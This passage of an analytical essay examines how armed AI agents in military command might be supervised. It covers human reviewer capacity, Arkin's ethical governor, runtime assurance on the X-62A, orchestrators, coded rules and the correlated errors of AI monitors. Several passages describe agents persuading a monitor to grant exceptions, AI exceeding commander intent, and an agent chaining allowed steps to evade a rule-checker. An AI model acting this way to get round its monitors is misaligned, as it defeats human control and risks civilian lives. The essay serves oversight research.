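Later experiments may be more informative. In May 2026 the Air Force tested three linked tools at once, and Ohlund again reported faster decisions while his team was still analysing the data (Host, 2026, *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment*). He said the experiments are moving to ambiguous problems with no perfect answer (Henley, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*), and many decisions about whether to strike are problems of this kind.

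### How many agents one person can check

Robotics researchers have a simple estimate, called fan-out, of how many machines one person can manage. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, define neglect time as how long a robot can work alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to bring it back up. Then:

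fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If a robot can work alone for 30 minutes and needs 10 minutes of attention, the operator can attend to three others while it works, so she can manage four in total.

Suppose 50 agents each make two proposals an hour. A single reviewer at headquarters would have 100 proposals to check every hour, or 36 seconds for each without a pause. Volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment spent about that long on the two fullest screens and still missed many harmful actions. If a proper check takes two minutes, one reviewer can do 30 an hour, so headquarters needs four reviewers. Calculating fan-out gives the same number. Each agent works alone for 28 minutes and then needs two minutes of attention, so one person can handle 15 agents, and 50 agents need four people.

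Four is too few in practice, because the formula assumes a person responds the moment an agent needs her. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add waiting time to the interaction time. An agent may wait because the operator is busy with another agent or hasn't noticed that it needs her. If a proposal typically waits two minutes, the reviewer's capacity falls from 15 agents to eight (28 ÷ 4 + 1).

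Cummings and Mitchell tested their version in a simulation in which each operator supervised four drones attacking air defences. Including waiting times cut the predicted capacity by up to 67%, mainly because operators lost track of what was going on. Even with a highly automated system that needed people only for exceptions, capacity fell by 36%, so putting the officer on the loop would not remove the problem. Cummings and Mitchell also cite evidence that people perform much worse when they are busy more than 70% of the time. Four reviewers with 200 minutes of checking each hour would be busy 83% of the time, and adding a fifth reviewer would reduce that to 67%.

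Other assumptions fit armed agents badly. Crandall and colleagues derive the formula for identical robots that work independently, whereas agents at the river share pictures and build on one another's conclusions. The formula also assumes that an operator can correct poor performance by paying attention, but attention cannot undo the damage once a shell has landed.

One person can direct more than 15 machines. In a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, one commander supervised a swarm of 100 robots of different kinds. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023) reports that his estimated workload often crossed the threshold for overload, but he completed the missions. But the robots were gathering information, and directing a swarm that scouts a city is much easier than judging 100 separate proposals to kill.

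The number of reviewers also depends on the army's choices. Olsen and Goodrich point out in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* that slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time. They consider this a poor solution when speed is the goal, but a commander who lets each agent make only one proposal an hour would halve the number of reviewers he needs. He can also choose what needs approval. In the second DASH experiment, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Checking each of one tool's solutions for two minutes would take at least 200 hours. A single reviewer who checked only the top answer to each problem could finish in an hour, with three minutes per problem. But she would be relying on the software's ranking of the solutions she didn't check, so the machine would again be making the selection.

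So the second premise is true if an army wants as many agents as it can run and won't pay for people to check them. Keeping five reviewers on duty for 50 agents takes 15 people across three shifts, which is expensive but possible.

### When the link is cut

Communication links do fail, and an enemy will try to make them fail. *Swarm of more than 100 drones controlled by one person* (engineers.scot, 2024) describes the DARPA swarms operating in streets where buildings impaired both satellite and line-of-sight communication. Olsen and Goodrich compare a communication delay to neglect by the operator, since in both cases the robot has to carry on alone for a while. Their examples of how engineers handle this include preset waypoints and safeguards against hazards, which help the robot move around safely without help.

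A drone that loses contact over the river has to do something, but it doesn't have to fire. It could fly home, wait or keep filming until the link returns. Cummings and Mitchell note that most unmanned vehicles can follow a preset plan when nobody is attending to them, though the mission is likely to suffer. Before the jamming began, the officer could also have approved a particular target for the next ten minutes, or a soldier on the near bank could approve the strike over a short-range radio.

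A cut link therefore rules out human approval only when the target can't wait, no earlier approval covers it and nobody is close enough to give a new one. This can happen to a drone hunting mobile launchers far behind enemy lines. But if agents may fire whenever they lose contact, the enemy can remove the human check by jamming the link. With the link cut, the commander also can't call off the attack if a ceasefire begins or he learns that the targets are ambulances.

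### An opponent that drops the check

The argument from competition is that whoever gathers information, decides and acts faster can "effectively lap the slower decision-makers", as Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* puts it. *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power* (Annett, 2026) argues that fighting across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace is too fast for people to follow unaided, and that the advantage is moving to forces that can act at computer speed.

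Suppose two armies have the same tools and each writes a strike plan in one minute, but one then spends two more minutes on a human check. If an enemy launcher drives away after two minutes, only the army without the check destroys it. If the launcher stays for an hour, the delay doesn't matter. The advantage of skipping the check therefore depends on how many targets disappear between the first minute and the third, which the DASH figures do not measure.

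The advantage of removing the human also depends on what errors the check would have caught. A plan made quickly gives no advantage if it uses the wrong sensor for the weather. Errors also waste ammunition and can kill an army's own soldiers, and an opponent who knows that nobody is checking has more reason to set out decoys.

If both armies drop the check, neither is faster than the other, but both make the extra errors. They might therefore prefer an agreement to keep it. But neither can easily see whether a person on the other side approved a strike, so each may drop the check out of fear that the other already has.

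Annett accepts most of the case for speed but still wants people to approve some decisions. She recommends shifting human authority as the pace of fighting and the risk of escalation change. She argues for a human in the loop on decisions that commit a force or could widen a war, and a human on the loop where the machine's pace matters most.

### Two essays from West Point

Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, goes further in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He rejects the common assumption that higher stakes make it more important to keep a human in the loop. He argues that high stakes in combat tend to come with little time, poor information and no chance to undo a mistake, and that people making last-minute decisions are least reliable under these conditions.

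Santoro gives the example of soldiers who see a white van after intelligence has linked one to a threat. Its colour proves very little, so they look at how it moves, when it appeared and whether it behaves unusually for the area. Santoro argues that if such cues are regular enough to guide a person, engineers can in principle build them into a model, despite the common claim that only a human on the spot can weigh them. If the person is instead relying on intuition while tired and under stress, he argues, nobody should stake lives on it. He adds that a situation too strange for a model trained on extensive data would probably defeat a lone operator as well.

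Any method of choosing which vans to strike also has to trade missed attackers against dead civilians. Santoro thinks armies should settle this balance in advance, in their doctrine and rules of engagement, instead of leaving it to whoever is on duty. He would keep people watching the system for signs of general failure, without second-guessing individual strikes.

Santoro's dilemma leaves out cues that are regular but missing from the system's data, for example when a patrol has just spoken to the van's driver. His wording allows for this, because the operator whose override he rejects has "no more information than the system itself possesses", and an officer who can call the patrol has more. A person who doesn't understand what she sees can also hold fire and ask, while a model may give a confident answer about something unlike anything in its training. Engineers can design a model to hold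 back when it is unsure, but someone then has to show that it recognises these cases. A person who watches only for a general pattern of failure has to see several failures before she can recognise the pattern, so she would probably be too late to save the first convoy of ambulances.

Ramos (2026) argues the opposite from his own experience in *We Shot the Wrong People*, which the same institute published on 2 October. In August 2009 he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it, so he authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

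Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, over open ocean and in structured airspace, where there is little to confuse a sensor, but he rejects them in close ground combat. A child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and he argues that telling these apart takes judgement about intent and context that AI "structurally cannot" replace. He would have welcomed a system that flagged contradictions in his information that day, but he objects to letting such a system make the decision.

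The story doesn't support choosing people over machines. Ramos had several sources that agreed, and he was still wrong. A machine with the same reports might well have fired too. His case rests instead on the claim about judgement, which he supports by describing AI as software that compares pixels with learned patterns. That description fits an image classifier better than an agent that can read a report about a missing hostage and look for blue clothing. People could test whether such an agent can distinguish a child at play from one planting a bomb. Santoro's confidence that engineers can model the relevant cues needs the same test.

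### What would follow if the premises were true

If all four premises hold for a task, such as defending a ship against a dozen missiles at once, nobody can approve each shot. The navy could put a crew on the loop, limit the system to a narrow class of targets that commanders approve beforehand, or place an AI monitor over it. For other tasks, an army could also slow the agents down or decide not to use them. The argument is not a reason to prefer the monitor to any of these alternatives, or evidence that a monitor would work. The miss rates of human approvers don't measure how many errors a monitor would let through. A monitor that sees the same three pictures as the agents may also mistake the ambulances for bridging vehicles.

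The premises also apply to the supervising AI. It should cope better than people with speed and numbers, because software is fast and an army can run more copies of it. But jamming would cut off a supervising AI at headquarters just as it cuts off an officer, so the AI would have to travel with the agents. Competition is a bigger problem, because supervision takes some time and sometimes blocks a good strike. An opponent who runs agents without it would have a small advantage, so the argument for removing the officer would also apply to the supervising AI. Anyone who wants to keep the supervising AI has to accept that preventing wrong strikes is worth some delay. They should then judge the officer's two-minute delay the same way, by comparing the errors she catches with the targets that get away.

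## What a supervising AI is and what it can stop

The term "supervising AI" covers four different kinds of system, so a commander has to know what a particular one does before comparing it with the officer. An orchestrator assigns tasks, a monitor judges actions, a rule-checker blocks actions that break coded limits, and a safety controller takes over when a measured limit is near. An army could install any of them and truthfully claim that an AI supervises its agents, even if the one it chose cannot stop a bad strike.

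### Four machines that share the name

| | What it receives | What it can do | Who sets its standard | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | The commander's goal and reports from each agent or vehicle | Assign, reorder and withdraw tasks | The commander, by stating the goal | Whether a task is lawful or wise, unless someone builds in a check |
| Monitor | Agents' messages, reasoning and proposed actions | Flag or block an action | Whoever trains it or writes its instructions | Anything missing from the record it reads |
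| Rule-checker | Facts in a fixed form, such as coordinates, target type and weapon | Block an action | Lawyers and commanders who choose the limits, and engineers who code them | Anything its data have no field for, and whether the data are true |
| Safety controller | Sensor readings, such as height, speed and position | Take over the controls | Engineers who choose the limits and the backup manoeuvre | The purpose of the mission, including who is about to be hit |

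One product can combine several of these functions, and people use "monitor" loosely for both judging and rule-checking. The monitor that enforced the commander's limits at the river was a rule-checker, since it only had to measure a distance and count strikes. A monitor in the narrower sense reads the whole proposal and judges whether it makes sense. Engineers would now usually build this kind from a language model.

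Suppose the agents again propose to shell the ambulances at the northern bend. The orchestrator moves on to the next task because the agents have found vehicles, as assigned. The safety controller doesn't intervene because the drone is flying level at a safe height. The rule-checker allows the strike because the vehicles are 900 metres from the hospital and the minimum is 500. Only the monitor might stop the strike. If its record includes the hospital's request for transport an hour ago, it could connect the request with the vehicles. If the record holds only the agents' three pictures, the monitor will probably miss the error too.

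### Arkin's ethical governor

In 2009 the roboticist Ronald Arkin and two colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology described a prototype rule-checker for armed robots, which they had built with US Army funding. They called it an ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe speeds. It sits between the software that chooses a drone's actions and the parts that carry them out, and it works as follows:

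1. The drone's software proposes to fire.
2. The governor converts sensor and mission data into statements such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a cultural landmark". Each identification has a certainty score, which must reach a threshold for that mission.
3. It retrieves the constraints that are active. Prohibitions come from the law of war and the mission's rules of engagement, while obligations to attack come from the rules of engagement alone. Changing the coded law of war takes a special two-key permission.
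4. If any prohibition applies, the governor suppresses the attack.
5. If no obligation applies, it also suppresses the attack.
6. If the attack passes both tests, the governor looks for a weapon and a release point that would keep the expected damage within an acceptable level. If it finds none, it suppresses the attack.
7. Whenever it suppresses an attack, it reports which constraint was responsible, so that the software or a person can plan again.

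In short:

permission to fire = target identified AND no prohibition applies AND at least one obligation applies AND expected damage acceptable

The third condition makes the governor stricter than a system that allows everything its rules don't forbid. The drone holds fire if a programmer forgets to write an obligation, but it may attack something it should have spared if the programmer forgets a prohibition.

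Arkin's team tested the governor in two simulated missions. In one, a drone detected enemy soldiers at a funeral, in a zone where it was allowed to attack. The governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In the other, a convoy had stopped between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor permitted the strike after calculating a release point for a 500-pound bomb that would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

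The second result depended on the order of the search. The program starts with the most effective weapon and tries a weaker one only if it cannot find an acceptable release point. In the demonstration's invented figures, the bomb had a 90% chance of destroying a small convoy and could hurt civilians up to 2,000 feet away. A Hellfire missile had a 20% chance and could hurt civilians up to 20 feet away. Because the program found an acceptable release point for the bomb, it never considered the missile, which might well have left the taxi unharmed. A human commander could defend the same choice, but here a programmer made it long before the mission, which makes it harder to say who is responsible for the passengers' deaths.

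The governor also relies on a large assumption, which its designers stated, that the drone can identify targets accurately and correctly estimate how certain each identification is. At the river, if the drone's software misidentifies the ambulances as bridging vehicles with high confidence, every later step works as designed and the governor permits the strike.

It is unclear whether any of this was used in a weapon. Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that researchers get little or no feedback after they hand in a finished project, and that only the Defense Department could say whether it would use the governor.

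### Runtime assurance

Some aircraft already have a different kind of supervisor, one that can take over the controls. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, ordered him three times over the radio to recover. The instructor understood the danger and had the authority to give orders, but he could not control the student's jet. At about the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled the jet up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

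Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, use this rescue to introduce runtime assurance, a method of letting a controller that nobody has fully verified operate a machine safely. The controller can be a person, as in the F-16, or a neural network. In the simplest design, called Simplex, the system repeats four steps many times a second:

1. The untrusted controller issues a command.
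2. A watchdog program works out whether a simple backup manoeuvre could still keep the machine within its limits.
3. If so, the command goes through unchanged.
4. If the last chance to recover is near, a switch hands control to the backup until the danger has passed.

The watchdog has to look ahead because a machine can be within its limits and already doomed. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet. If a car can brake at a rate *a*, its speed *v* is safe at a distance *d* from the wall only if

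v² ≤ 2ad

A car travelling at 30 metres per second that can slow by 8 metres per second every second needs about 56 metres to stop. The backup therefore has to brake before the car comes within about 56 metres of the wall, even if the controller would not brake until 50 metres.

Engineers have to verify only the watchdog, the switch and the backup. Hobbs and colleagues point out that this verification doesn't get harder as the untrusted controller grows more complex, and that engineers don't need to repeat it when the controller changes. This is a major advantage for armies, whose agents may run on a new model every few months. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a system whose backup doesn't need to be verified in advance, because the system checks the backup's commands as it runs. In a case study,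 it provably prevented collisions among F-16s even though the neural networks flying them sometimes gave unsafe commands.

The guarantee applies to a mathematical model of the aircraft, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that it no longer holds when the real aircraft departs significantly from that model. The guarantee also depends on working sensors. Auto GCAS must not start a recovery if a system that supports it has failed, because a faulty navigation unit might cause it to roll the aircraft upside down and pull into the ground. The rule is sensible, but it leaves the pilot without Auto GCAS's protection after such a failure.

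False alarms influenced the design just as much. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off. The designers therefore ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. They also made Auto GCAS wait until the pilot had less than 1.5 seconds left to save the aircraft, by which time an alert pilot would already have acted.

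Newer designs modify the controller's commands gradually instead of switching. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) assesses several on the strength of their guarantees, how much they restrict performance, how much computing they need and how hard they are to certify. It favours Simplex where computing power and time are short, because blending two controllers is hard to verify and optimising each command takes more computing.

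### What the X-62A flights tested

The US Air Force Test Pilot School has used its X-62A VISTA, a heavily modified F-16, to fly AI under this kind of protection. According to The Air Current, an aviation news site, the aircraft has "safety trips" that engineers first proved in the late 1990s and that monitor more than 200 limits. When the jet nears one, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. The school kept this system unchanged when it installed machine learning software, which its chief test pilot, Bill Gray, called "completely unproven robots", in 2022.

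In 2023 AI agents flew the X-62A in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, coming within 2,000 feet of it at 1,200 miles per hour. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights. This result is encouraging, but it covers only the pilots' interventions, not the times automatic safeguards tripped, so it doesn't show how often the AI came near a limit.

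A newer system called Guardrails flew on the X-62A in September 2024. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, explain that it needs a model of the aircraft, a limit in mathematical form and a backup manoeuvre, in this case a level turn of 180 degrees. It mixes the pilot's command with the backup's:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup, where λ = e^(−βh)

Here *h* is the smallest safety margin the aircraft would have if it began the backup manoeuvre now, and *β* sets how sharply the system takes control from the pilot. With *β* at 1, the pilot has 95% of the control when *h* is 3, about half when *h* is 0.7 and none when *h* is 0.

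Guardrails passed all 14 of its tests. The pilot was human, and in some tests deliberately tried to break the limits on height, position and g-force. The flights showed that Guardrails can restrain someone who pushes towards a known limit. Its mathematics would apply equally to an AI, but an AI might push in ways that a test pilot would not think of.

In the simplified model, capping the command at 4 g keeps the aircraft below 4 g, but in one flight test the measured force exceeded that limit by a fraction of a g. Singletary and colleagues attribute this to the delay between a command and the aircraft's response. This excess would not hurt a pilot, but an equally small error at the edge of a no-strike zone could put a shell on a hospital's tents. Engineers would therefore have to draw the coded boundary further out than the real one.

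In a simulation reported in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), a runtime assurance system had to steer a simulated X-62A, flown by a neural network, away from another aircraft. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes a hypothetical flight test, "Have Leash", in which a safety pilot could still take over at any time.

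In April 2026 an AI agent aboard the X-62A used live infrared data to intercept another aircraft. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that, in a separate programme, the school tested "enhanced safety rules" for keeping autonomous vehicles within limits set by users. The announcement does not explain how the rules worked or how often they took effect. Pilots can still disengage the AI, including in the missile-evasion tests described in The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026).

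The AI on the X-62A has flown under an automatic safety system, with a person in the cockpit as backup. A drone over the river has nobody in the cockpit, so its last protection would have to be a manoeuvre, such as circling or flying home. The rough equivalent for a strike is to hold fire, but that is not always safe, because a ship that holds fire while missiles approach may sink. The limits in the Guardrails flights all concerned the aircraft itself, so a drone can obey every one of them and still bomb an ambulance.

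### What orchestration software does

The orchestrator is the supervising AI that the Pentagon is most visibly buying. In January 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) offered up to $100 million in prizes for one. According to Defense One (2026), it is meant to let commanders direct mixed groups of drones from different makers. DIU's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) specifies software that turns a commander's spoken, written or touch commands into tasks for machines and coordinates them as a fleet. Companies compete in a series of sprints and drop out if they fail one.

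The announcement mentions no function for checking whether a task is lawful or blocking it if it is not. Lt. Gen. Frank Donovan, who directs the Autonomous Warfare Group, said that commanders should be able to express "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities" in plain language. He also wants the human, whom he calls the ethical decision-maker, to understand at all times what the system is doing and why. The orchestrator would therefore have to accept constraints and explain its actions, but a person would still make the moral check.

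An orchestrator can accept a constraint and still fail to enforce it. Suppose the commander at the river tells an orchestrator to keep fire away from the hospital. The orchestrator has to work out which building he means, how far "away" is and which agents need the instruction. If it picks the old hospital, it will give every agent the wrong location, and they will all obey. The orchestrator cannot catch this mistake by consulting its own plan, but a separate rule-checker with the correct coordinates could.

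Agent Network's launch statement leaves a similar gap. Lumbra's role is to supply orchestration technology, and the Department of War promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" during development and fielding. The statement does not specify who or what will provide that oversight, and it describes no AI that checks the agents' proposals, though the department may have one it has not made public. The statement puts commanders in charge of every decision, so the orchestrator it describes is subject to a human check.

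Companies also offer checks by other agents. Scale AI's *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026) describes a scenario in which an agent detects a possible attack and triggers a swarm of others to compare data feeds and confirm the threat. The system then prepares countermeasures for a commander to approve. The scenario is a sales pitch, not a report of a working product. The swarm could prevent many errors by checking whether a warning is true, but it would not check whether the countermeasure is lawful. Scale also recommends releasing agents within "clear policy envelopes", with the stated purpose of helping operators recognise situations that go beyond the agents' training. Such an envelope warns operators but does not necessarily block anything.

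### No-strike zones and "excessive" harm

Two requirements of the law of war show the limits of coded rules. Distinction requires attackers to tell fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

A no-strike zone covers part of the principle of distinction and is easy to code. For example, the rule-checker can calculate the distance from the aim point to a hospital and block the strike if that distance is under 500 metres. The calculation is exact, but someone has to supply the hospital's position, and that position may be wrong if a field hospital moved that morning.

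The rest of distinction depends on recognising people and vehicles, which a formula can't do from coordinates. Arkin's governor compares the certainty score with a threshold. Even if the scores are perfectly accurate, with a 90% threshold one in ten of the targets that only just reach it will be misidentified. Raising the threshold spares more civilians but lets more attackers go, and someone has to decide how many of each is acceptable.

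Proportionality is even harder, because judging whether harm is "excessive" means comparing two things that have no common unit. Arkin's prototype replaced the comparison with a grid of five levels of military necessity and four levels of expected damage, from none to high. Each of the 20 combinations is either permissible or forbidden. At necessity level 2, only low damage or none is permissible. At level 5, high damage is also permissible, so the grid sets no upper limit on harm for the most important targets.

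The designers called these values purely hypothetical, and an army could write a stricter grid. Whatever values the army chooses, the machine only looks up an answer that people have already given. People also have to score each target. If a staff officer raises the river crossing from level 4 to level 5, high civilian damage becomes permissible even though the situation at the river is the same.

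Michael Santoro would probably welcome this kind of grid, since he wants armies to settle such trade-offs in advance. A grid is consistent, and lawyers can debate it without a deadline. Its weakness is that military advantage changes during a battle. Destroying the pontoons matters a great deal at midnight but much less at 2 a.m. if the enemy has already crossed somewhere else. The army therefore needs a person or another AI to judge how the score should change as the battle goes on.

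An army could give this judgement to a language model, which can weigh facts that a grid cannot include and write out its reasons. Annett and Giordano (2025), in *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, argue that such reasons would not be enough. A record of which data counted most in a recommendation does not explain why the action was right, and they think current AI cannot imagine alternatives or understand other people's suffering. They do not test this claim about AI, and a model can list alternatives when asked. Their point about records is stronger, because a log may show that a model predicted six civilian deaths and recommended the strike, but the army still has to explain why six deaths were acceptable.

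### Rules that engineers can verify and models that judge

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish verification, checking whether engineers built a system correctly, from validation, checking whether they built the correct system. The 500-metre rule is easy to verify because an engineer can prove that it blocks every aim point inside the circle. It may still fail validation if the hospital has moved or if 500 metres is too short a distance for the weapon.

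Nobody can give a comparable proof for a monitor that is itself a language model. Its input is text and images, so nobody can list every proposal it might receive, and a small change in wording may change its answer. Hobbs and colleagues note that even neural networks that control machines are often too complex for rigorous guarantees. Testers can only run the monitor on many cases and count its failures.

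Test results give weaker assurance than a proof. If a monitor blocks all 300 harmful proposals in a test, the testers can be about 95% confident that its miss rate is below 1%. The civil aviation target for certain failures is less than one in a billion flight hours, and showing that by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure. These figures assume that real cases resemble the test cases, but an enemy will look for cases that don't. Testers therefore need to measure how often real monitors catch harmful actions rather than infer it from the monitors' design.

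A language model can still flag things that no one wrote a rule for, such as the hospital's request for transport. So there are good reasons to use it alongside coded rules, provided that it can only add refusals. If a strike needs permission from both the rule-checker and the monitor, the monitor can at worst block a good strike or let through a bad one that the rules also allow, so the 500-metre guarantee still holds. If the monitor can grant exceptions, the guarantee fails whenever the monitor wrongly grants one, for instance because the agents have persuaded it that the hospital is empty.

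The guarantee can also fail earlier, when a person or an AI turns a commander's words into code. Annett and Giordano call it "insubordination by algorithm" when an AI does something unexpected that goes beyond its commander's intent. A coded limit can contain some of this, since an agent with a surprising plan still cannot fire inside the circle. But if an orchestrator built on a language model draws the circle from a spoken order, the rule-checker will enforce that circle even if it is in the wrong place. Before the agents start work, the officer could check on a map whether the hospital is inside the circle.

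## How well AI supervisors catch errors

There is little public evidence on how well one AI system supervises others in military work. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that agents weaken eight assumptions behind the established methods. Passing the tests may therefore not be good evidence that a system will behave the same way in the field. One of the eight assumptions concerns whether people can supervise the system, a problem they identify but do not assess.

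Most measurements therefore come from civilian software and laboratory tests. The arithmetic of combining checkers applies to any agent. Models from different companies make many of the same mistakes, and they probably do so when supervising military agents too, though the overlap may be larger or smaller for drone pictures than for exam questions. Miss rates and false alarm rates from civilian tests do not apply to military agents. A command to delete a database looks dangerous to anyone who reads it, but an order to fire at the northern bend looks the same whether the vehicles there are bridging trucks or ambulances.

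*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) reports a rare military test, in which a monitor supervised simulated agents that arrange casualty evacuation and supplies. In one scenario, an agent obtains a protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, amends the cargo list and sends the aircraft over. Each step is permissible on its own, but the amended list mentions ammunition, which an aircraft under a medical emblem may not carry. The monitor checks where things are, what happened earlier and what the text contains. Without the monitor, all nine rule-breaking sequences succeeded in both the evacuation and the supply missions. With all three checks, none succeeded, and the monitor blocked no legitimate sequences. With only one or two of the checks, a substantial share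 of the rule-breaking sequences still succeeded.

The monitor got these perfect scores in a simulation whose scenarios its own designers wrote. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot check actions that bypass it and cannot rely on forged evidence. It works mainly by fixed rules, and even its text check is a list of words, so the test is weak evidence about monitors that are language models.

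### How much a second checker adds

Suppose a monitor misses 10% of harmful actions and an army adds a second monitor that also misses 10%. It is tempting to multiply the two rates and conclude that only 1% of harmful actions will get past both, but that is correct only if their errors are independent. In general:

both miss = m₁m₂ + ρ × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

Here *m₁* and *m₂* are the two miss rates, and *ρ* is the correlation between the errors, which is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when two equally good monitors always miss the same actions. The second term is the excess of joint misses over the rate expected if the errors were independent. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) uses the same kind of excess to measure shared errors between AI judges, without rescaling it into a correlation.

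If two monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the share of harmful actions that both miss is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5%. Out of 1,000 harmful actions, the first monitor misses 100. The second catches 45 of those, compared with 90 if its misses were independent of the first monitor's.

A less accurate checker can therefore be a better addition than a more accurate one. Suppose the army adds an officer who misses 40% of harmful actions, about the rate among the people in Yan's experiment who approved every action. If her errors are independent of the monitor's, 4% of harmful actions get past both, compared with 5.5% for two correlated monitors. This advantage disappears if her errors correlate with the monitor's by more than about 0.1, which could easily happen if she looks at the same three pictures.

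Adding a monitor also adds false alarms. If two monitors can each block a strike, and each wrongly flags 1% of acceptable strikes, together they block up to 2% of acceptable strikes.

### Models from different makers share mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random guessing would give 33%. In a larger set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% for guessing. More accurate models shared more errors, even when different companies had built them.

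Kim and colleagues also had models mark one another's answers. A model overrated weaker models because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, gave AI judges pairs of answers and asked which was better. They summarised a group of *n* judges by the number of independent judges that would supply as much information:

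equivalent judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × average error correlation)

The results below are for the same 400 pairs. The open-weight models, which anyone can download, are much smaller than the others.

| Judges | Number | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Majority vote correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | 5 | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
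| Those three plus three Gemini models | 6 | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All of the above | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, yet together they supply less information than two independent judges would. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as equally accurate independent judges would. The formula for joint misses gives nearly the same ratio. If two judges are each wrong 8% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong in 4.8% of cases, compared with 0.6% if their errors were independent.

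The table also shows that the five open-weight models are more independent than the three strong ones, but their majority is wrong far more often, so an army shouldn't simply choose the most varied group. On a second set of questions, about the safety of answers, the strong models lost most of their advantage, and the mixed group's majority did slightly better than theirs (71.3% correct against 68.0%). The best mixture therefore depends on how good the strong models are at the task, which an army would have to measure on its own targets.

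Large panels of AI judges supply few independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that nine models supplied about two, and that adding similar models would never raise the total above about 2.6. The best single judge matched or beat the panel on every dataset except one, where the panel's lead was negligible. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) reports that 32 models supplied roughly two votes. Replacing one or two of the strongest models with much weaker ones made the panel more accurate and its votes more independent, because the strong models largely duplicated one another.

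Some of these shared errors may come from ambiguous questions or mistaken answer keys. But when Hossain, Yousefi and Lim adjusted for how hard each pair was for the weaker models, the correlation among the strong models barely changed on the study's main set of questions. The cause also matters less to a commander than the result. If a blurred thermal image makes an ambulance look like a truck, all his AI monitors may misread it.

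*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested a task closer to supervision than judging which of two answers is better. Models looked for 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. One fresh review by the model that wrote the material, plus one by GPT-5.4, found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two fresh reviews by the original model. Adding a different model helped, but the mixed pair still missed 43%. Part of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer, since two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair. A cheaper model from another company scored no better than the original. Song is the sole author, could not verify all the older session records, and excluded one run of uncertain origin, so other researchers should repeat the test before anyone relies on these figures.

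### When harmful actions are rare

Most of an accurate monitor's alarms can still be false. Suppose agents take 10,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the acceptable ones. It will flag nine harmful actions and about 100 acceptable ones, so only about one in twelve alarms will be real.

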